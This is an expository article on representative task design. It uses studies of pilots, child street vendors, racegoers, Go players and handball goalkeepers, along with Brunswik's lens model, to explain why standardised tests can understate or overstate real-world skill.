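# Representative task design: why standardised tests can miss what a skilled performer can do in practice

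## Tests, performance and capability

Representative task design is a way to measure skill under controlled conditions, using test tasks that keep the features of the real situation that skilled performance depends on. It addresses the concern that someone may do well in practice but badly on an ordinary test, or the reverse. Psychologists encountered this concern when testing people, and evaluators of AI systems now face it too.

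The worry that tests miss what someone can do depends on a distinction between capability and performance. Capability is what a performer can do under stated conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Performance is what the performer does on a particular occasion. An evaluator sees only performance and has to infer capability from it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a machine has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". The definition applies equally well to people. "Reliably" rules out a single lucky success, and "tried" allows for someone who could have succeeded but didn't make the effort.

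Other fields define these terms differently. In *Capacity, Capability, and Performance*, a study of motor activities in young children with cerebral palsy, Holsbeeke, Ketelaar and colleagues (2009) used capacity for what a child can do in a standardised, controlled environment, capability for what the child can do in daily life, and performance for what the child does do in daily life. A child might manage stairs in the clinic and be able to manage them at home, yet still be carried up by a parent every evening. Under the definition above, climbing stairs in the clinic and climbing them at home are two capabilities because the conditions differ, so a claim such as "she can climb stairs" needs to state the conditions.

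The glossary of Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, defines a test as "a systematic sample of behavior" from which someone draws inferences about knowledge, skill or ability. ETS (2014) uses the word for questionnaires and portfolios as well as exams. In a standardised test, every performer gets the same material, instructions, time and scoring. A constraint is a feature of the situation that limits or guides action, such as the information at hand, the time left, the tools, the rules or the possible responses. The criterion is the measure of performance in practice against which an evaluator checks a test. ETS gives college grades and job performance ratings as examples.

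### Three tests of one pilot

Suppose an airline wants to know whether a pilot can land in a crosswind, a wind blowing across the runway. On the approach, she points the nose partly into the wind so that the aircraft stays in line with the runway. In the last seconds before touchdown, she straightens the nose with the rudder and uses the ailerons, the control surfaces on the wings, to stop the aircraft drifting sideways. The airline gives her a written exam, a button-press reaction test and a simulated crosswind landing.

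The written exam tests some of the knowledge that flying requires. In one question, the pilot calculates how much of a 20-knot wind at 30 degrees to the runway blows straight across it, which is 20 × sin 30°, or 10 knots. In another, she chooses the correct order of control movements from four options. But the exam leaves out the seeing and moving involved in flying, and almost all of the time pressure. It gives her the wind as a number, whereas in the cockpit she would also have to judge the current wind from the runway's drift in the windscreen. The multiple-choice question also shows her the right answer among three wrong ones, help she would not have in flight.

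In the reaction test, a lamp lights up and she presses a button as fast as she can. The test keeps the need to respond quickly to something visible but removes nearly everything else. She doesn't have to work out where to look or choose what to do, because there is only one lamp and one button. Her response also doesn't affect what comes next, unless someone designs the test that way. In a landing, each correction changes the aircraft's path and therefore what she sees next, so a clumsy correction creates a problem that she then has to solve.

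The simulated landing keeps that loop between action and consequence, along with the view of the runway, the controls and the few seconds available for using them. It is what ETS calls a performance test, in which people do relatively realistic tasks instead of answering questions. The ETS glossary gives landing an airplane as an example, along with parallel parking and removing an appendix. But the simulator leaves out parts of a real landing. If the cabin doesn't move, the pilot doesn't feel the sideways push in her seat. She is in no danger and has not been awake for fourteen hours. She also knows in advance that the test is about crosswind, which she would have to notice for herself on an ordinary working day.

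Which of the three tests is best depends on what the airline wants to know. If it wants to know whether the pilot remembers the crosswind limit for her aircraft, the exam is better than the simulator because it is cheap and direct, and her steering cannot affect the result. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, makes the general point that validity is a property of what scores mean and how people use them, rather than of the test itself. The reaction test may be a valid measure of how fast she presses a button, but the airline would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of how well she lands.

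### Why evaluators standardise

If evaluators skip the tests and watch a pilot fly in the field, nobody has to argue about whether the task is real. That is a great advantage, but the evaluators also lose several things they need.

One advantage of standardised tests is fair comparison. Suppose two pilots each make 100 landings. Pilot A makes 90 in calm air, 81 of them smooth, and 10 in strong crosswind, 5 of them smooth. The airline sends Pilot B to the windy airports because she is good, so she makes 10 landings in calm air, all of them smooth, and 90 in strong crosswind, 63 of them smooth. B is better in calm air (100% against 90%) and in crosswind (70% against 50%), yet A has 86 smooth landings in total and B has 73. If each made 50 landings of each kind in a simulator, at the same rates, A would score 70 and B 85. The field record is accurate, but it ranks the pilots wrongly because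 they faced different conditions. An analyst could correct for the wind if someone had recorded it, but often no one has. In many lines of work, skilled people tend to receive the harder cases.

Another is repeatability. ETS defines reliability as the consistency of scores across administrations, versions of a test or raters, and counts lucky guesses and a lenient or strict rater among the sources of error. If an observer and the pilot disagree about whether she corrected too late for a gust of wind, they cannot repeat the landing in the same conditions. In a simulator, they can run it ten times and have a second rater score it without knowing the first rater's marks.

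Standardising also lets evaluators isolate causes. If they raise the crosswind from 10 knots to 20 and keep the aircraft, runway and visibility the same, a change in a pilot's landings probably comes from the wind. It could also come from practice or tiredness, but evaluators can deal with those by varying the order of the conditions. On real flights, a strong crosswind tends to arrive with rain, low cloud, delays and a tense co-pilot. An observer may also ride along for months without seeing the wind that the airline is worried about. When it does arrive, a cautious pilot may sensibly divert to another airport, and the observer won't see how she lands in it.

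The International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, a framework that the World Health Assembly approved in 2001, makes the same distinction when assessing disability. CDC's overview, *The ICF* (2024), defines "capacity" as what a person can do in a standardised environment, often a clinical assessment, and "performance" as what the person actually does in their usual environment. It describes two men with spinal cord injuries who both have difficulty moving and walking. One, aged 30, has restricted participation in employment and in using public transport because of barriers in transport and building design. The other, aged 35, has no problems in employment, sport or leisure, helped by building design, equipment, schooling and family. Someone who saw only their daily lives could easily think the second man was less injured. In the framework, the gap between capacity and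 performance is a guide to what to change in a person's surroundings.

Field observation and standardised testing cannot replace each other. Field observation alone does not separate the person's contribution from that of the surroundings, while a standardised setting uses uniform surroundings that may be unlike any place where the person has to act. Uniform conditions can also set different tasks for different people, as small print does for someone who can barely see it. ETS requires the same conditions for most test takers but makes exceptions for those who need accommodations, for instance because of a disability.

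### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A test can miss a capability that the performer has, or overstate one. A pilot might fail the written exam but land the plane very well, or pass every test and still run off the runway the first time she lands on a wet one.

Messick gives the standard account of how either comes about. He calls what a test is meant to measure the construct, such as reading comprehension or, here, skill at landing in a crosswind. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. He holds that all assessments have both problems, so the practical concern is how much of each a given test has.

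Irrelevant difficulty pushes scores too low. Messick's example is a subject-knowledge test that requires a lot of reading, on which poor readers, or people with limited English, score lower than their knowledge warrants. Our pilot may read slowly and miss weather questions that she would have answered correctly aloud. Irrelevant easiness pushes scores too high, as when a music student "sight-reads" a piece that he has drilled for weeks. Similarly, a pilot who has practised on the simulator's one runway, with its steady wind from the left, may have learnt a sequence of hand movements that would be useless if the wind came from the right.

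A narrow test can underrate some people and overrate others. Because the exam leaves out steering, it underrates a pilot who steers superbly but has forgotten her trigonometry, and overrates one who has memorised the textbook but cannot hold a centreline. The group's average score might look about right even though the airline hires the wrong people.

Messick warns that irrelevant variance is a particular concern in "authentic" simulations of real tasks, because a rich context contains many clues, and people use clues to make a complicated situation manageable. Using some of those clues is part of the skill, but others exist only in the simulation. In a flight simulator, for example, one pilot might read the wind from a windsock, as pilots do in real flight, while another has noticed that the simulator's fan grows louder just before a gust. The two may produce identical landings.

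Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. He points out that undue reading demands distort a score meant to measure subject knowledge, but are relevant if the score is only meant to predict a criterion that itself requires reading. Slow reading makes the pilot's exam a worse measure of what she knows about weather, but may make it a better predictor of how she will do in a job full of manuals. An evaluator cannot judge whether the score is wrong without first stating which claim it is meant to support.

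### Why success and failure count differently

If a pilot repeatedly lands a simulator well in winds she could not have rehearsed, then she can do it under those conditions, because she must have had whatever such a landing requires. That she can also do it in a real aircraft at the end of a long day is a further inference, which may or may not be sound.

If she fails, the reason may be that she cannot land in a crosswind. It may also be that a rudder pedal was stiff, the picture lagged behind her movements, the instructions were unclear, or she thought the exercise pointless. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* makes the same point, that failed performance need not mean the underlying competence is absent. Research on cognitive development depends on this distinction. *Competence and performance revised*, a paper on how children come to understand other minds, describes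 how an experiment's design can limit what a child is able to show and so hide what the child knows. Experimenters who reduce those limits have observed competence in younger children.

An airline can learn much more from a pilot passing a simulator test than from her failing it. Let *m* be the probability that a capable pilot fails, and *g* the probability that an incapable one passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the pilot is capable by (1 − *m*)/*g*, and a failure multiplies them by *m*/(1 − *g*). Suppose the simulator is awkward, so that *m* is 0.3, but very hard to land by luck, so that *g* is 0.02. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that she is capable to about 97%, while a failure lowers it only to about 23%.

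Success is not always more informative than failure, though. For a single exam question with four options, *g* is 0.25, since someone who knows nothing can guess, and *m* might be 0.05. A correct answer then raises the probability from 50% to only about 79%, while a wrong one lowers it to about 6%, so the airline learns more from a failure. Success proves capability only when the performer achieved it through the skill in question and not through luck, a leaked answer or a noisy fan. When a test is easy to pass without the skill, success loses most of its advantage as evidence.

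Repeating the test does not necessarily make failure stronger evidence of inability. If the pilot fails three times for unrelated reasons, the same arithmetic brings the probability for the awkward simulator below 3%. But if the same stiff pedal causes all three failures, the second and third attempts add nothing. The test would still be highly reliable in the technical sense, because it would give the same wrong answer every time. It is more useful to change the suspected obstacle and test her again, for example after fixing the pedal, explaining the task or giving her a practice run. If she still fails after those changes, that failure deserves far more weight than the first.

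Someone who explains away every failure as a fault of the test makes the claim of capability impossible to refute. *Competence and performance revised* objects to a milder form of this habit, in which researchers treat whatever limits performance as extraneous to the competence they care about. It uses the example of children's pragmatic inferences, roughly their guesses about what a speaker means beyond the literal words, to argue that setting such factors aside is sometimes implausible. The same difficulty arises if the pilot lands well in silence but badly when the radio is busy. At a busy airport, dividing attention between the runway and the radio is part of landing, so an evaluator who switched off the simulator's radio as a distraction would get a misleading result.

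Every test leaves something out, and much of what it leaves out does no harm. In a simulated crosswind landing, the grass beside the runway can be left out unless pilots use the texture of the ground to judge their height. Without wind, the task is plainly no longer a crosswind landing. Other features, such as the radio, fatigue, surprise and the push pilots feel in the seat, are less clear-cut, and common sense is a poor guide to whether they matter. An evaluator needs to know which features of practice can be removed without changing what the test measures.

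## How standard tests can miss skill

Some psychologists think that standard tests tend to strip out the features that skilled people rely on. Their argument is short:

1. Skill consists largely of adaptations to particular conditions.
2. Standard tests remove those conditions.
3. So a low score on a standard test need not show a lack of skill.

Here, an adaptation is something a person has learnt that works because of particular features of the situation. A stallholder whose prices all end in 0 or 5 can get very quick at adding them without getting much quicker at adding other numbers. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are in random positions.

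One good example would be enough to show that standard tests can miss skill. It is harder to say how often a low score misleads, and by how much, because that depends mostly on how much of the skill is specific to the setting where it is used. We would learn almost nothing from a general test if the skill were almost entirely local, whereas a low score would nearly always indicate low skill if it were mostly general ability with a little local knowledge added.

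### Arithmetic in the market

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) studied five children who worked as street vendors in Recife, Brazil. Posing as customers, the researchers asked what a purchase cost and how much change was due, and the children got 98% of these sums right. The researchers later gave them a more formal test of the same kinds of sums, with pencil and paper available. The children got 74% right when the sums were set in short stories and 37% when they were given only as numbers. One child worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from the price of three, and reached 140. On paper, the same child worked out 35 × 4 by carrying the 2 from 4 × 5 and adding it to the 3 before multiplying, and wrote 200.

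At the stall, the child would probably have noticed that 200 was too much for four coconuts, but on paper there were no coconuts to check the answer against. Nerves about being tested cannot easily explain the gap between 74% and 37%, because both scores come from the formal test.

Five children are too few to show how common this is. Banerjee, Duflo, Spelke and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds in India, as MIT News reports in *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*. In Kolkata, researchers posing as shoppers approached 201 working children and asked, for example, for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change from a 200-rupee note. By the second try, the children were right 95 to 98% of the time. The researchers then gave them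 a standardised national maths test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could solve two subtraction problems with two-digit numbers. The results were similar for 400 working children in Delhi, where only about 15% of those also at school had average proficiency in maths.

These scores are hard to compare because the written test asked for different operations and the market score allowed a second attempt. A third study, of over 200 children in Delhi, made a fairer comparison by giving working children and schoolchildren without jobs similar problems under the same conditions. With limited time and no pencil or paper, 85% of the working children solved a market transaction, against 10% of the schoolchildren. On written division and subtraction, with pencil and paper, the schoolchildren did better, by 59% to 45%. An examiner who set only the written problems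 would have thought the schoolchildren somewhat better at arithmetic, while one who set only the market problem would have thought most of them could hardly do it.

The schoolchildren's results show that standard tests can also overstate skill. In the second study, the team tested 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, 96% could solve typical school problems. In a make-believe market the figure fell to 60%, and a lack of paper or time cannot explain the drop because the pupils still had both. In MIT News, Banerjee attributes it to the pupils having learnt an algorithm without understanding it. The working children seemed to use round numbers, for instance by turning 43 × 11 into 430 + 43. Duflo observes that the working children did better on problems that suited this trick, while the schoolchildren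 did not.

The researchers also gave both groups a word problem about a boy who buys two vegetables at a market. Without any aids, roughly a third of the working children solved it, compared with fewer than 1% of the schoolchildren. Most of the working children failed at a written version of something they do all day, which suggests that much of their skill depends on the market setting. But they were still over thirty times as likely to succeed as the schoolchildren, so some of the skill must transfer. Saxe also reports some transfer in *Candy Selling and Math Learning*. Child sellers used their street methods on school problems, and those with schooling used limited parts of school mathematics in their selling.

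The working children's low scores on the written tests are badly misleading if taken to mean that the children cannot do arithmetic. But many of them do seem unable to do division on paper, as the scores suggest, and a child who wants to finish school needs to be able to do it.

### Racehorses and Go

An IQ test leaves out far more of the situation than a page of sums does. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker (1986) compared the IQs of 30 regular racegoers, 14 of them experts at handicapping and 16 non-experts. Handicapping means estimating each horse's chances from the published facts about it. The experts' average IQ was 100.8 and the non-experts' was 99.3, both close to the population average of 100. Ceci and Liker also found that regular racegoers, including some with low IQ scores, combined many variables in very complex ways to pick their horses.

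Detterman and Spry (1988) reanalysed the data and found that IQ did seem to matter among the experts. Its correlation with picking the correct top horse was 0.35 for the experts and −0.25 for the non-experts, or 0.59 and −0.42 after correction for unreliable measurement. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, think this casts some doubt on the claim that IQ is unrelated to success, but note that the samples were very small. Ceci and Liker replied to the reanalysis in *Stalking the IQ–Expertise Relation* (1988).

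A rough calculation shows that the samples are too small to settle much. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.74. With 16 people, the interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.66 to 0.28. Both intervals include zero, so the critics have not shown that IQ helps experts. The original comparison is also imprecise. If IQs in the two groups had the usual spread, the experts' true average could be anywhere from about 10 points below the other group's to about 13 points above it.

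The study supports the claim that some people with low IQ scores reason in complex ways about horses, which is enough for the argument's conclusion. It can't show that IQ is irrelevant to handicapping.

In a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that such knowledge does not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. This supports the idea that skill is tied to conditions, but if a hint is enough for people to use their knowledge, they probably just hadn't recognised that it applied. A standard test usually gives no such hint.

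In a study of the board game Go that Hambrick and colleagues describe, Masunaga and Horn (2001) gave 263 players, from beginners to professionals, standard tests of reasoning, short-term memory and perceptual speed, along with Go-based tests of the same abilities. They measured skill by asking players to choose moves in positions they had not seen before. The standard tests correlated 0.18 with skill on average, and the Go-based tests 0.46.

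Tests with these correlations would still misjudge many people. If scores and skill both follow the usual bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.18, about 44% of people who score below average on a general test would be above average at choosing moves, compared with 50% by chance. For the Go-based tests, with a correlation of 0.46, the figure would be about 35%. These tests also have an advantage because working with Go positions already involves part of what playing Go requires.

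Among Go players, fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, correlated 0.27 with performance on a move-choice task but had no significant correlation with official rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the task may have been somewhat artificial because it presented novel positions, whereas a skilled player in a real game can steer towards familiar ones. If they are right, the task made general reasoning look more important than it is in tournaments, even though it used Go positions.

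### General and sport-specific tests of athletes

Sports scientists have argued for decades about whether standard tests miss skill. *An Assist for Cognitive Diagnostics in Soccer* (Musculus, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches. In the cognitive component skills approach, researchers give general tests, usually done by pressing buttons on a computer, and expect athletes to score higher than non-athletes. In the expert performance approach, researchers use tasks from the sport and expect better athletes to score higher than weaker ones.

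Researchers have found that athletes have the expected advantages on both general cognitive tests and tests specific to their sport. *Physical Load Affects Perceptual-Cognitive Performance of Skilled Athletes* (Schapschröer, Lemez and colleagues, 2016) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Voss and colleagues (2010) found that athletes did better on general tests of processing speed and attention. Mann and colleagues pooled studies of perceptual and cognitive skill in sport, and found that experts responded faster and more accurately, and looked at fewer places for longer each time. Kalén and colleagues (2021) later combined both kinds of test in one meta-analysis. More skilled athletes did better on both, but the gap was larger for decision-making in the sport than for general cognitive functions.

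So athletes' advantage is not limited to tasks from their own sport. But a difference on a general test doesn't show that the general ability is part of the sporting skill. Schapschröer and colleagues mention two other explanations, that sports training is a form of cognitive training and that physical fitness improves the brain. People with quick reactions may also be more likely to stay in a sport. Each of these could make footballers press buttons faster, and a coach could still learn little from the test about who plays football well.

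To separate general speed from trained speed, an experimenter can keep the signal the same and change the required response. Helm, Reiser and Munzert did this in *Domain-Specific and Unspecific Reaction Times in Experienced Team Handball Goalkeepers and Novices* (2016), which compared 15 goalkeepers, who had played for 14 years on average, with 15 men who did other sports. Everyone stood in a handball goal and watched a screen for a picture of a ball. In two tasks they lifted a finger from a button, and in two others they made a save-like movement towards a corner of the goal. Nobody could anticipate the signal, because its timing varied and there was no thrower to watch.

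Reaction times usually cluster around a typical value, with a tail of slow responses. Helm and colleagues therefore reported both the mean and μ, the centre of the cluster, which a few slow responses affect less. All times below are in milliseconds.

| Task | Goalkeepers' mean | Novices' mean | Gap in means | Gap in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a finger from one button | 192.7 | 213.3 | 20.6 | 11.1 |
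| Lift a finger from the left or right button | 228.7 | 250.0 | 21.3 | 10.0 |
| Move a hand to one of two corners | 218.4 | 258.9 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Move a hand, or a hand and foot, to one of four corners | 280.5 | 321.2 | 40.7 | 36.5 |

The goalkeepers' lead was larger on both measures when they moved as goalkeepers do. When they pressed buttons, their lead in μ was small enough to be due to chance, so a club that recruited goalkeepers with a button-press test would miss most of these men's skill. However, the change in their lead between tasks was statistically significant for μ but not for the mean. Helm and colleagues give reasons for preferring μ, but a result that depends on the choice of measure needs to be replicated. They also concede that the goalkeepers may have had some general advantage in speed, and that selection might explain part of it.

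The results of a fifth task fit the theory less well. A second picture appeared 156 milliseconds after the first, as if a thrower had feinted, and the player had to switch hands. Helm and colleagues expected the goalkeepers to lose less time than the novices on the second movement, but both groups were about 44 milliseconds slower than in the ordinary two-corner task. The researchers then suggested that the task was probably not specific to goalkeeping, because in a real seven-metre throw a goalkeeper usually has time to finish one reaction before starting the next. That may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and if researchers can reclassify a task whenever experts show no advantage, no result could count against the claim that skill is specific. They could test the explanation fairly easily by lengthening the gap between the pictures and seeing whether the goalkeepers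 then lose less time than the novices.

A test can also look like the sport while measuring something general. Musculus and colleagues built football versions of two standard computer tests and gave them to 77 elite youth players. The players stood in a circular arena ten metres across, with images projected on its walls, and answered by passing a ball into one of two goals. In one test, they sorted letters into vowels and consonants, or numbers into odd and even, depending on where the symbols appeared. Results on this test agreed acceptably with those on the computer version. In the other test, players responded to the direction of a central figure and ignored the figures beside it. Results on the first football version of this test did not agree acceptably with those on the computer version. The researchers redesigned the pictures and tested 63 adult players, and response times on the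 two versions then agreed acceptably.

Musculus and colleagues were checking whether the new tests measured the same general functions as the old computer tests, so they were right to look for agreement between the two. Such agreement doesn't show that the new tests measure skill at football. Someone who passes a ball to the left because K is a consonant kicks as a footballer does, but chooses the pass for a reason that wouldn't apply in a match.

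The boldest claim for general tests in football is that executive functions predict success (Vestberg et al., 2012). Executive functions are the processes people use to control their thinking, such as suppressing an impulse or switching between rules. Players in Sweden's higher divisions scored better on a standard test of these functions than players in lower ones, and scores were related to goals and assists over the following seasons. This is better evidence than a comparison of athletes with non-athletes because it relates scores to later performance in matches. But the study was small, and the researchers did not compare the test's predictions with those of a football-specific test. The result gives clubs some reason to think general tests are informative, but it doesn't show that they could replace watching someone play.

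### The case for general tests

General tests can do some things that specific tests can't, such as compare people across fields, though the research so far may make them look like poor substitutes. A Go player and a goalkeeper can take the same reasoning test and get scores on the same scale, but a Go problem can't be made comparable with a save. Someone who wants to know whether memory declines with age in both groups, for example, needs a common scale.

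General tests also work for people who have never done the task. An airline can't choose trainees by asking them to land in a crosswind, because almost all of them would fail, including those who would later make excellent pilots. The objection that a general test leaves out people's adaptations to the task doesn't apply here, because the trainees haven't had the chance to develop any.

General ability tests predict to some extent how trainees will turn out. Hambrick and colleagues report that scores on tests such as those used by the American armed services correlate about 0.50 with performance in job training, and that they also predict job performance, even after long experience. Results for experts in games and music are less clear. Across 19 studies of chess, general abilities correlated 0.22 with skill on average. Fluid intelligence correlated 0.33 with skill among unranked players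 and only 0.10 among ranked ones, as one would expect if players relied more on their knowledge of chess as they improved. But nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked ones were adults, and the studies measured the two groups' skill in different ways.

Selection could also make general ability look unimportant among experts. If people who find chess difficult tend to give it up, those who remain will be more alike in ability, so ability will explain less of the difference between them. Ability might still be the reason they kept playing. A low correlation between general ability and skill among ranked players is therefore weaker evidence that skill is domain-specific than it looks.

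Two other studies measured working memory, a general ability to hold information in mind while using it, alongside knowledge or practice. Among 155 students with varying experience of poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the differences in skills such as judging a hand, and working memory explained about another 7%. Among pianists, practice explained 45% of the differences in sight-reading, and working memory explained another 7.4%. Working memory did not matter less for people with more knowledge or practice in either study.

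This evidence most weakens the premise about what skill consists of. Adaptations to particular conditions clearly make up a large part of skill in the market, at the Go board and in the handball goal. But working memory, reasoning and perhaps speed also contribute, and some of what people learn in one setting carries over to another. The conclusion still holds because it is only that a low score *need not* show a lack of skill. A low score on a general test is still some evidence of a lack of skill, and for a beginner it may be among the best available.

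Many standard tests in common use remove the relevant conditions, but standardising does not require this. Helm and colleagues gave every man the same pictures, instructions and scoring in the save-like tasks, as they did in the button tasks. The save-like tasks had no thrower, so they left out the anticipation that goalkeepers depend on, but they kept enough of goalkeeping to reveal an advantage that the button tasks had mostly hidden.

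## Ecological validity and representative design

Psychologists know they need a reasonable sample of people to generalise about people, but the psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that they rarely apply the same rule to situations. He proposed that experimenters sample their test situations from a defined population of real ones, as pollsters sample voters, and he called this representative design. Evaluators who test skill this way don't have to guess which features of practice matter, because a large random sample of real situations should contain them in roughly their usual proportions.

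### The lens model

Brunswik's proposal grew out of a theory of how people judge facts that they can't observe directly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the theory with someone guessing a stranger's age. The observer can't see the age, which Brunswik called the distal variable, but can see cues such as hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. Each cue is an imperfect guide, since some people go grey at 30. The observer combines the cues into a judgement. Brunswik drew the cues fanning out from the distal variable and converging on the judgement, like rays of light passing through a lens.

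The ecological validity of a cue is the correlation between the cue and the fact being judged, for instance between greyness of hair and age. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the observer's judgement. Achievement is the correlation between the judgement and the fact, so it measures how well the observer judges.

If the stranger is wearing a hat, the observer can rely more on skin and posture. Brunswik called this substitution of one cue for another vicarious functioning, and he thought it central to how people cope with an uncertain world. A test that shows people only one cue gives them no chance to substitute another.

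Ecological validities are facts about the surroundings, so a researcher can measure them without testing anybody. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports early results from Stanford Seidner, who compared where things appeared in magazine photographs with how far away they were. Things higher up in the picture tended to be further away, with a correlation of about 0.6. Brighter spots did too, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Seidner had just 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue, so these figures are rough. Still, someone who judged distance mainly by brightness would probably be relying on the wrong cue.

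### An equation for achievement

In the 1960s, researchers working with Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, turned the model into an equation:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

To use it, a researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the fact, and another weighted sum that best predicts the observer's judgements. The symbols then mean:

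- *r*ₐ is achievement, the correlation between judgement and fact.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the fact and its best prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the fact is.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judgement and its best prediction from the cues. It measures how consistently the observer follows one set of weights.
- *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It measures how well the observer's weights match the right ones.
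- *C* is the correlation between what the two predictions miss, for example because the observer has noticed a cue that the researcher left out.

The equation has two terms because the fact and the judgement each split into a part that the weighted cues predict and a leftover part. The leftovers don't correlate with the cues, so judgement and fact can agree only through the predicted parts or the leftovers.

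Suppose that for our observer of ages *R*ₑ is 0.8, *R*ₛ is 0.9, *G* is 0.95 and *C* is 0.1. The first term is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.684. The second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.436, or about 0.026. Achievement is therefore about 0.71. This observer would gain slightly more from becoming perfectly consistent, which would raise achievement to 0.76, than from learning the perfect weights for judging age, which would raise it to about 0.75.

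Suppose an experimenter replaces the strangers with people whose looks reveal less about their age, so that *R*ₑ falls to 0.5 while the other three numbers stay the same. Achievement drops to about 0.47, although the observer is judging in exactly the same way. Achievement therefore describes how well a person judges in a particular population of situations, so the experimenter's choice of situations partly determines the score.

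### Tying and untying variables

In an ordinary experiment, which Brunswik called systematic, the experimenter changes one or a few variables and holds the rest constant. Brunswik thought this tended to produce correlations that don't occur outside the experiment.

Sometimes the experimenter ties variables together. In a classic test of length judgement, the observer compares two lines at the same distance. The longer line also casts a longer image on the retina, so physical and retinal length correlate perfectly, and the experimenter can't tell which one the observer responds to. Similarly, in many experiments of Brunswik's day, rats always found food on the right, or always behind a black door, though cues outside the laboratory are rarely that dependable.

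A factorial design can separate variables that normally go together. The experimenter picks a few levels of each variable and uses every combination equally often, so the variables are uncorrelated. Brunswik's example is an experiment from the 1930s in which rats pulled strings. It had five variables at three levels each, which makes 243 combinations, and one rat for each. Some combinations may be very rare in practice, or impossible. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, note that the design comes from agricultural research, where unusual combinations matter less because researchers can later create the conditions they tested. Psychologists usually want to know how people manage in conditions that already exist.

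Untying can make a real skill disappear from the results. Suppose a melon's sweetness depends only on how long it ripened on the vine, which the grower records on a label. Call this cue A. An expert buyer never reads labels. She goes by the yellow patch where the melon lay on the ground, which is cue B, and B correlates 0.8 with A. Her achievement is also 0.8, because the outcome follows A exactly and her judgement follows B exactly. If half the melons are sweet and half have a yellow patch, a typical hundred looks like this:

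| | Yellow patch | Pale patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ripened long (sweet) | 45 | 5 |
| Ripened briefly (not sweet) | 5 | 45 |

The buyer judges 90 of the melons correctly. An experimenter then gives her a factorial test with 25 melons in each cell. Using the same method, she gets 50 right, as she would by tossing a coin, and her achievement falls to zero. In the lens model equation, *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are 1 in both cases, and only *G* changes, from 0.8 to 0. *G* fell because the experimenter changed the mix of melons, so it can't be read simply as a measure of the buyer's knowledge.

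The factorial result is still useful because it shows that the buyer isn't responding to ripening time itself, so she would judge melons less accurately if growers began turning them in the field. The market sample is a poor way to discover this, since only 10 melons in 100 distinguish a buyer who reads A from one who reads B, compared with 50 in the factorial test. Brunswik wanted to separate the variables afterwards, with statistics such as partial correlation, but that takes many cases when the cues are closely related. An evaluator should sample the market to learn how the buyer does her job, but may well do better to separate the cues when the question is which one she uses.

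### Sampling situations as well as people

Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains that Brunswik's method rests on the principle that researchers may generalise only to circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists applied this principle only to the people they tested, which Brunswik called a double standard. In one of his examples, 274 judges rated the intelligence of 12 children from their appearance. With only 12 children, an observed correlation of zero between rating and intelligence would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.57, and adding more judges would barely narrow this range. Another report described a crowd that failed to tell a railway president from a criminal, but the crowd judged only those two people.

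Brunswik illustrated his approach in a study published in 1944. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine. At random moments, he asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. He also made his own estimate, then measured the object and its distance. Dhami and colleagues report 180 situations, but Brunswik gave the number as 174 in his later book. Of these, he analysed the 93 in which the object lay at right angles to her line of sight.

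Her estimates correlated about 0.99 with the true sizes. This is less impressive than it looks, because the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest and Brunswik worked with logarithms. He acknowledged that the correlation could be this high despite occasional errors by a factor of three or four. Someone who judged everything to be exactly twice its real size would have had a correlation of 1. Among objects over 10 centimetres, where the range was narrower, the correlation was still 0.95. She did clearly worse when she tried to judge how large things appeared, as a painter would. She also tended to underestimate the size of distant objects relative to near ones, so Brunswik could show that this laboratory finding also held on an ordinary day.

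The participants were one student and the experimenter, who gave similar estimates. Brunswik thought this was tolerable because people are probably more alike than situations are. That seems reasonable for judging the size of a chair, but much less so for a skill like landing an aircraft, where the test is meant to measure differences between people.

Brunswik described three ways to make a set of situations representative. He preferred random sampling from a defined population. The second was to cover the whole population, which he recognised might be infeasible. The third was to "canvass" situations, for instance by filling quotas for different kinds of situation, which he regarded as a primitive form of coverage. He also used compromises himself. For one study, he and a colleague drew faces by combining features factorially and left out the unrealistic ones.

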